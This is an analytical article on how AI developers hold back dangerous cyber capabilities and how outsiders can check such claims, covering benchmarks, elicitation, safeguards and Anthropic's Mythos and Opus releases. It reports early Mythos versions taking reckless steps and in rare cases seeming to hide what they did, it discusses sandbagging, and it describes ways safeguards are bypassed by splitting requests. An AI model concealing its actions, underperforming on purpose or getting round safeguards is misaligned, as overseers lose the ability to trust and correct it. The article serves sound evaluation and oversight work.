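# Voluntary restraint in developing dangerous AI capabilities, and how outsiders can verify it

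## What it means to hold back a dangerous capability, and how capability is measured

Voluntary restraint in AI development is a developer's choice not to build, improve, release or use a dangerous capability that it could have. Dangerous capabilities are skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies usually announce their restraint in blog posts or in system cards, the technical documents they publish alongside a new model. Outsiders rarely see the training data, unreleased models or internal schedule behind an announcement, so they have to judge it from other evidence.

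Most of that evidence concerns cybersecurity, where models have advanced fast. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Cyber skill is also easier to test than biological skill, because an attack on a computer either works or fails, and testers can try it on their own machines.

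### Four forms of restraint

Companies use much the same language for four different acts, and each leaves different traces.

Capability restraint means keeping a dangerous skill out of a model, either by leaving out the training that would produce it or by reducing the skill afterwards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement (November 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find exploitable flaws for defenders. An outsider would need to see the training data and the list of tasks on which the model practised to confirm Anthropic's claim. Whether the model lacks the skill matters more to a potential victim, and an outsider would have to test the finished model hard, with nothing blocking its answers, to find out. The two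 checks can give different results, because a model can pick up a skill its developer did not intend to teach.

A developer practicing release restraint leaves the capability in the finished model but withholds the model from the public or limits who may use it. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale. To confirm the rest, outsiders need a list of the people with access, a record of how the company uses the model internally, and some assurance that nobody has stolen its parameters.

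Safeguards are refusals, filters and account checks that block misuse of a model people can otherwise use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Fable 5 is available to everyone and passes queries on certain risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, is available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same split. An outsider can test safeguards by trying to get round them from an ordinary account, but also needs the unblocked version to know what the safeguards are blocking. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with and without its filters. With filters off, the model built 120 working attacks. With the default filters on, it was stopped before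 its first action in 88.2% of cases and made no progress towards an attack in the others. Those runs used ordinary prompts, so they are little evidence of how well the filters would stop a determined person who disguises the request.

Pacing means slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Outsiders can't detect it by examining a finished model. They would have to observe when training runs start and how much computing power they use. They would also need to know the schedule the company would otherwise have kept, since a delay caused by late chip deliveries isn't restraint. Tracking pace through pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) or capability indices (single numbers computed from many tests) has been proposed as a partial solution.

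### Where a skill comes from

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar predictions slightly more accurate. The model learns much of what the text contains, which can include program code, bug reports and accounts of old attacks. A developer who wants to keep certain knowledge out of the model can filter the pretraining text, as researchers have done with biology.

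Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use this phase to shape the model into an assistant and teach it what to refuse.

A company that leaves security exercises out of training therefore closes only one route to the skill. A model can also learn it from pretraining text and from ordinary programming practice, since a model that understands a memory error well enough to repair it has learned much of what it needs to trigger one. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to this sort of general improvement. "Not deliberately trained" describes the company's intentions and exercises, so it can be true of a dangerous model.

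### How a capability test works

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 "capture the flag" challenges from security competitions, in which a player must break into a small, purpose-built system and read a secret string, the flag. In one challenge, the model receives the address of a server and the files of a login page. One file reveals the user name and password, and another contains a bug that lets an attacker skip the one-time code. The files contain only a dummy flag, so the model has to attack the server to get the real one. The model works in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with security tools. It writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses what to try next, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. It scores 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else.

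Evaluators choose every part of that procedure, and their choices affect the score. For its Cybench runs, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave models a command line and the programming language Python, allowed three submissions per challenge, and averaged the results of three separate runs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues allowed one two-hour attempt. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) instead set a limit of 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They considered this fairer because a spending limit penalises models with expensive output and a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers.

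Testers who want to measure a model's underlying skill want its safeguards off. ExploitGym used special access programmes that remove a company's filters, but these don't remove the refusals a model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks on safety grounds, and ExploitGym counted each refusal as a failure, as if the model had been unable to do the task.

### From puzzles to working attacks

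Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best models, working without hints, solved only challenges that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real software, which is larger and messier than puzzles, using 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects. The model gets the code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which shows that it triggered that particular flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, covers the whole sequence of finding a flaw, demonstrating it and patching it.

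Crashing a program, however, falls far short of breaking into a machine. An exploit is an input that uses the flaw to give an attacker control of the machine, and a third group of benchmarks tests whether models can produce one.

Anthropic and Mozilla, the browser's maker, built the Firefox 147 test. It gives a model 50 categories of crash in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. The model must pick a usable crash and develop it into an attack that copies a secret file. It gets five trials per category, with half marks for partial control. The design is weak because a few easy bugs can account for almost the whole score. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model achieved full code execution in 72.4% of trials, and almost every success used the same two bugs. With those two bugs removed, the figure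 fell to 4.4%.

ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and scores models on 16 graded steps rather than pass or fail. The lowest step is reaching the faulty code. Higher steps include, in order, causing a crash, reading and writing memory inside the engine's protected area, breaking out of that area, and running code of the model's choosing. A program does the grading without an AI judge. For example, to test whether a model can read memory, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it.

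ExploitGym is the broadest of the three, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and must capture a flag that only unauthorised code could reach. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had got in another way, which would not matter to an attacker. Anthropic later ran a version with 869 tasks on Opus 5 and related models. Each model judged its own exploits, so an outsider would want someone else to repeat the judging.

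A model's results depend as much on the defences in the test as on the bugs. ExploitBench leaves V8's normal protections on. The Firefox test omits the browser's outer sandbox, and ExploitGym's headline results come from programs with standard protections switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched those protections back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts an attack from start to finish, come closer to real conditions. The British government's AI Security Institute described the newest of them in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

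### Saturation

These tests quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score at or near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, both solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave them. On CyberGym, the best score was about 20% in 2025. Mythos Preview scored 83%, and by July 2026 Anthropic had dropped the test as saturated. When ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, only one publicly available model had managed full code execution, on one bug. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

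That 100% score needs a second look because published tests, and discussions of the bugs in them, can end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI built a new test from recently disclosed flaws for this reason. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's results, lists 39.0% for Astra on an ExploitBench set from June to August 2026. Memorization may account for part of the drop from 100%, or the newer bugs may be harder, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

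Saturation makes restraint harder to check. A company may say that it has kept one model weaker than another, but a test on which both get full marks cannot show whether this is true.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that builds a working exploit without copying it from memory can build exploits. A failure shows only that the model failed with those tools, in that time, on that attempt. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Someone warning about danger needs only one success, while a developer claiming restraint has the harder job of showing that the capability is absent.

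How close a model's score comes to the best it could do depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its ability through tools, prompts, computing time or extra training. In the original CyberGym study, turning on GPT-5's "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, raised its success rate from 7.7% to 22.0% without changing its parameters. On ExploitBench, an automatic message telling Opus 5 to keep trying when it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 steps to 10.14.

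More time helps some models but not others. Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave two models six hours per task instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well past two hours. A plateau like Opus 4.6's is decent evidence of a real limit, at least with those tools and prompts. A developer who wants to be believed when it says a model lacks a skill ought to publish scores over time, because a single score from a short run doesn't show whether the model had stopped improving.

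Low scores can also be deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an industry association of AI developers, recommends checking whether a poor result reflects lack of ability, a refusal, or "sandbagging", meaning that the model underperforms on purpose. A developer can produce the same result by supplying poor tools, setting a short time limit, or leaving refusals switched on, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so deliberately or carelessly. The score alone does not show whether a model is incapable or was badly tested, so outsiders learn more from the set-up, the transcripts and a chance to rerun the test.

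### Risk thresholds and dual use

Companies act on these measurements through safety policies that set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger protection or a halt. The top level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. In August 2026, weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI took the lower-bound problem seriously by treating doubt as a reason to act. Anthropic reasons similarly about biology, where it treats models as able to help with known weapons although it cannot say so with full confidence. It adds that once the matching protections are in place, a model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This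 is sensible for a company managing risk, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

Setting a threshold for cyber skill is harder because the skill is dual-use. The same exploit that opens a system to a thief shows its owner which flaw to repair first. While testing models on CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues found 34 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reported them to its maintainers. Holding back the skill would deprive defenders of this help, so companies try to restrict particular uses. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, which is mostly what defenders do, and blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to work. This rule rests on a judgement about who usually makes each kind of request, and it blocks some honest researchers too.

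### Four questions for every claim

The same four questions apply to every case of restraint: what did the developer claim, what evidence exists, who saw that evidence, and what would a false claim have looked like?

The exact words of a claim matter because the four forms are easy to confuse. "We did not train for it", "we do not sell it" and "we block it" are three different claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. Outside testing also varies in strength. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 for its ability to speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access through the interface that programmers use, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, though a reader who saw only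 the words "external testing" might have assumed that it was.

The question about false claims is the most useful of the four, and announcements address it least often. A company that had quietly trained a model on security tasks could publish the same statement as one that had not, along with a modest score from a short test. A company could withhold a model from release but use it internally every day. Filters could block the blunt requests that reviewers try first but miss a patient attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces. A company whose new data centre was running late could claim that it was delaying out of caution.

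## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it did not plan to put it on general sale. The company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that open access would help attackers before software maintainers could respond. It instead gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source projects so they could repair their systems first. This is a case of release restraint because the model kept the skill and Anthropic limited who could use it.

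### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme, reports that in a few weeks of testing the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

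Maintainers had already patched those flaws, so outsiders could examine them. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw, a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company held that exact description in April. Few claims about AI capabilities can be checked this well. However, the hash proves only that Anthropic knew of the flaw, not how much the model helped to find it.

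The system card compares Mythos Preview with two earlier Claude models, and *Section 3* gives the values from its charts.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (35 of the 40 puzzles) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| CyberGym | 83% | 67% | 65% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 84.0% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| Firefox 147 without the two most-used bugs, at least partial control | 85.2% | 7.6% | 12.0% |

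Cybench was already saturated, but on CyberGym Mythos Preview closed about half the distance between Opus 4.6's score and a perfect one.

The gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models was widest on Firefox, although two bugs accounted for nearly all of Mythos Preview's full code execution. Without them, the model still gained at least partial control, such as a crash it could steer, as often as before. Anthropic counts four different bugs that Mythos Preview could exploit to achieve full code execution, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two most-used bugs were removed. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had picked them out as the best candidates and then got stuck on them. The results support the fairly narrow claim that Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at gaining partial control of the browser's engine, and could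 achieve full code execution with a handful of bugs.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own model, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the model could exploit weakly defended systems.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic sold access to the model only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

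The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored for misuse with classifiers, automatic detectors that sorted requests into three groups: work with almost no honest purpose, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some honest uses, such as developing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers flagged these requests without blocking them, because defenders needed to do much of the flagged work. Only Anthropic could use the flags to check whether partners were keeping to the terms.

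According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the company to withhold this one. The decision was therefore entirely voluntary, and no written rule governed when the hold would end. Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs of models in this class before it released them widely, but it set no test for when those safeguards would be good enough.

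### From one withheld model to tiers of access

Anthropic relaxed the restriction in stages. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company added about 150 organisations to the programme. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to the Glasswing group. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Opus 4.8 answered Fable 5's queries on cybersecurity and biology. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways round the guardrails and found no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats the safeguards in all areas.

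In April, the public could not use the model at all. From June they could, through Fable 5, and only a filter prevented them from using its cyber capabilities. A flaw in the filter would now matter far more than it had under Glasswing, where Anthropic had vetted every user.

The US government then intervened. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an announcement that Mythos 5 was "currently unavailable" and a later one that export controls on it had ended. Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. The press reported that the government had also forced Fable 5, the public model, off the market. The announcements on that page concern only Mythos 5, the restricted model, so they don't confirm those reports. If Fable 5 was withdrawn, the line soon returned, since Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. From outside, a model withdrawn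 by government order looks the same as one its developer chose to withhold, although only the developer's choice is voluntary restraint.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. The tiers cover Mythos models and general models such as Opus 5.5, with fewer of the usual blocks.

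By then the model that Anthropic had withheld in April was no longer exceptional. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, cites figures showing that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage attack test built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic now reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the tasks may have changed between the two measurements. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, so Anthropic now sells the public a model that appears far more capable than the one it thought too dangerous to sell in April. Anthropic relies on safeguards to block the model's dangerous capabilities.

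### What the delay bought

Anthropic argued that withholding the model would give defenders a head start. The length of that head start depends on when attackers could get a similar model elsewhere. The most likely source was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model's release under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Z.ai released the weights before the end of August, less than five months after the Glasswing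 announcement.

Z.ai had also held back a release for two weeks, but it objected to longer restraint. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, say the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Glasswing's launch list included many of the largest technology firms, which gives that complaint some force, though Anthropic also included open-source maintainers and gave them money.

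How close GLM-5.3 came to the Mythos models depends on the test. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but that benchmark is saturated. On ExploitBench, which left more room for scores to differ, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The older Mythos Preview is the fairer comparison for judging the head start, and GLM-5.3 came close to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

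Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Anthropic is assessing a competitor here, and it chose the attacks. Finding that a free rival is dangerous and that Claude's protections hold helps Anthropic's sales and supports its argument for restricted access. Testers who don't sell a rival model also support the claim about capability. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, which on 17 September called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The US government has its own rivalry with China, so a check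 from a third country is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as skilled at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The lack of refusals fits Anthropic's finding about weak safeguards, though it does not confirm the percentages. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, Irregular saw the model reconstruct code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs it examined. Some of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore be recall, a problem Irregular has also seen in closed models.

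Estimates of the general lag put the head start in context:

- AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skill. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the same model with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.
- Epoch AI's October estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a little longer.

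A company that withholds a cyber-capable model can thus expect to delay general access to such capabilities by about half a year if the other leading developers also restrict their models, though they may not restrict them as much. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

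The value of those months depends on what defenders did with them. Finding 10,000 serious flaws is a large result, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the maintainer repairs it and users install the repair, so the count is an upper limit on the benefit. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It is weak evidence either way, because attackers rarely disclose their tools and a month is a short time. If there are still no reports of such attacks after a longer period, it could mean that the head start worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

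GLM-5.3 also bears on a dispute about how Mythos acquired its cyber skill. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's technical findings, quotes the company calling the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests deliberate reinforcement learning instead. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without the list of training tasks. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, says that it shares its base with GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from later training. The page calls the cyber skill "emergent", while Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both indicate that later training alone can produce a jump of this kind.

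If cyber skill comes with general coding ability, every developer's next model will have it, and withholding one model only delays the spread. If it takes deliberate training, developers could leave that training out, or try to reduce the skill, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7.

### The charge of hype

Some critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's account of the episode, reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and was released to the public without a catastrophe. Anthropic also stood to gain from the alarm, because describing a product as too powerful to sell is good advertising. Claims Journal notes that Mythos drew attention while the company was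 pushing towards a stock market listing. Even Wiblin, who had presented an explainer video that critics called alarmist, later answered "50/50" to the question in his title, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

In June, Epoch AI tested the charge against the public evidence, looking separately at Anthropic's claims about finding flaws and building exploits.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single cyber index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the exact lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI also found that the models had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received in April,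 and because several of the benchmarks were close to saturated. Only one of the four tests that most raised Mythos Preview's position was Anthropic's own, so this part of the claim does not depend on trusting the company.

The claim about finding flaws is weaker. No unsaturated benchmark measured that skill in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may have contributed to the rise, but Anthropic had also just offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, showed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program,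 so this does not show that those models would have found the flaws themselves.

The best single test may be the scan of curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. After its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That still saves defenders time, because a person has to check every report.

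So the sceptics are partly right about discovery and mostly wrong about exploits. The benchmarks show that a good part of the danger was real. They don't reveal Anthropic's motive, since a company can be sincerely worried and still welcome the publicity.

### Use inside the company

Outsiders could confirm that Mythos Preview was not on general sale, but hardly any could see what Anthropic did with it. Most of what they know about that comes from the system card. Anthropic opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Staff came to use it broadly, often with more permissions and less supervision than they had given earlier models. In a survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

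Using the model internally also carried risks. Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task and, in rare cases, seemed to hide what they had done. Withholding the model from the public did not reduce these risks, and it left Anthropic with a tool that its competitors could not buy.

Anthropic disclosed all of this voluntarily. Had it left those pages out, the public would have seen the same product page and list of partners. The public would also see the same things if a developer kept a model off the market because it lacked the chips to serve many customers, but said it was being cautious. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see the company's forecasts of computing capacity.

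## Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5: cyber skill reduced or left untrained

On 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and said it had tried to make the model less skilled at cyberattacks. In July it released Opus 5 and said it had not deliberately trained that model on security tasks. Both are claims of capability restraint. Unlike filters and vetted access, this kind of restraint still works if someone gets past the filters or steals the model, because they cannot use a skill the model lacks.

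### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic wrote in brackets in its Opus 4.7 launch post that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". That is, it tried to reduce the model's cyber skill relative to its other skills, without making the whole model weaker. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an unofficial Chinese translation, repeats the point and reports that the model's cyber skill was roughly level with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which the company had expected because of the experiment.

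Anthropic did not name the method, and several fit the description. It could have filtered security material out of the pretraining text, dropped security exercises from reinforcement learning, or rewarded the model for failing at them. The method matters because a model that never saw the material has little skill to recover, while one that learned to fail may still have the skill. Anthropic also did not say how large a reduction it was aiming for or how much the attempt reduced ordinary coding ability. The most useful missing number is the score of the same model trained without the reduction. The phrase "experimented with efforts" would be true even if the efforts had failed.

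Outsiders could not easily fill these gaps. Opus 4.7 was the first model on which Anthropic tried the filters it wanted in place before widely releasing Mythos-class models. Anthropic later reported that these filters cut the model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software, from 73.1% to 7.1%. An ordinary customer who reran this public benchmark would therefore mostly have measured the filters. Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program to have some blocks lifted, and the British institute AISI tested a version of the model before release.

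### The scores of Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 was clearly more capable overall than Opus 4.6. According to the security blog post *Two Red Bars*, Anthropic's launch chart shows a gain of 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and 5.3 points on operating a computer. The CyberGym score fell from 73.8% to 73.1%, while Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

A successful differential reduction would produce this pattern, but an ordinary release could too. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web and the only other score on the chart that fell. Anthropic had no safety reason to weaken web search, so a score can evidently fall that much unintentionally.

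The other cyber tests don't all point the same way.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Cybench (35 puzzles) | 100% | 96% |
| Firefox 147, partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox 147, full code execution | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Anthropic dismissed the slight Cybench difference as negligible. It may not exist, since *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the AI blogger thezvi, gives Opus 4.6 the same score, 96%. On Firefox, the new model gained partial control about twice as often as the old one, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reduction in exploit skill. Either the method did not reduce this skill, or general improvement outweighed the reduction.

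In AISI's test, by contrast, Opus 4.7 completed fewer steps of an attack on a simulated company network than Opus 4.6 had, and neither model finished the attack. In its best attempt, Opus 4.7 completed work that AISI estimated would take a human expert about five hours. AISI warned that the failure does not prove the model could not attack a small, weakly defended company, because it might have succeeded with a larger computing budget or more attempts.

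Anthropic's own tests had a similar limit because they were run at the default effort level with extended thinking off, though the model could use a separate tool to stop and think. These settings allow a fair comparison among Claude models if all of them ran the same way. They are poorly suited to showing that a skill is weak, because thinking had nearly tripled GPT-5's score on CyberGym in the original study.

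Overall, the model did better than its predecessor at coding and about as well at cyber tasks. This is mild evidence of a differential reduction in cyber skill and suggests that any effect was small.

### Why Opus 4.6 has two scores

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported a CyberGym score of 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Nine days later, in the Opus 4.7 documents, it reported 0.74 for the same model (73.8% in the more precise launch chart). Anthropic explained that it had changed the settings of the software that runs the test to draw out more of the model's cyber ability.

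The change of settings raised the score by about 7 points, ten times the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If Anthropic had used the better settings only for Opus 4.7 and kept the old figure for Opus 4.6, the new model would have appeared to gain 6 points, and readers would have concluded that the reduction had failed. Anthropic did the right thing by retesting the older model and explaining why, but a less careful developer could make a reduction appear or disappear by choosing which models to retest.

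Even with identical settings, a gap of 0.7 points would be too small to interpret. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks. If each is treated as an independent trial, the score of a model that solves about 73% of them will typically vary by roughly 1.1 points by chance, and the difference between two such models' scores by about 1.6 points, more than twice the observed gap.

The Firefox test is even noisier. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 gained partial control in 45.2% of trials. In May, it reported at least partial control in only 35.2% for the same model. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that the figures for Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 came from a newer run and had shifted slightly, but it does not mention Opus 4.7's ten-point drop. An outsider trying to measure a small reduction would need to know whether the drop came from a rerun or from a mistake in one of the documents.

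### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, six weeks after Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, it was somewhat stronger than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. Its CyberGym score rose to 78.8%, and it produced a full Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. With safeguards on, neither model scored on the Firefox test. Anthropic does not mention the reduction experiment in the card's cyber section, so readers cannot tell whether the company dropped it, or repeated it but general progress outweighed its effect.

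Anthropic said that it had not trained Opus 5, released on 24 July, on cyber tasks, but it did not claim to have reduced the model's cyber skill. The table compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the model reserved for vetted defenders, using results without safeguards. One of the tests, OSS-Fuzz, is Anthropic's own. It gives the model an entry point into fully patched open-source software, with no hint of where a flaw might be, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control of the program.

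| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | – | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
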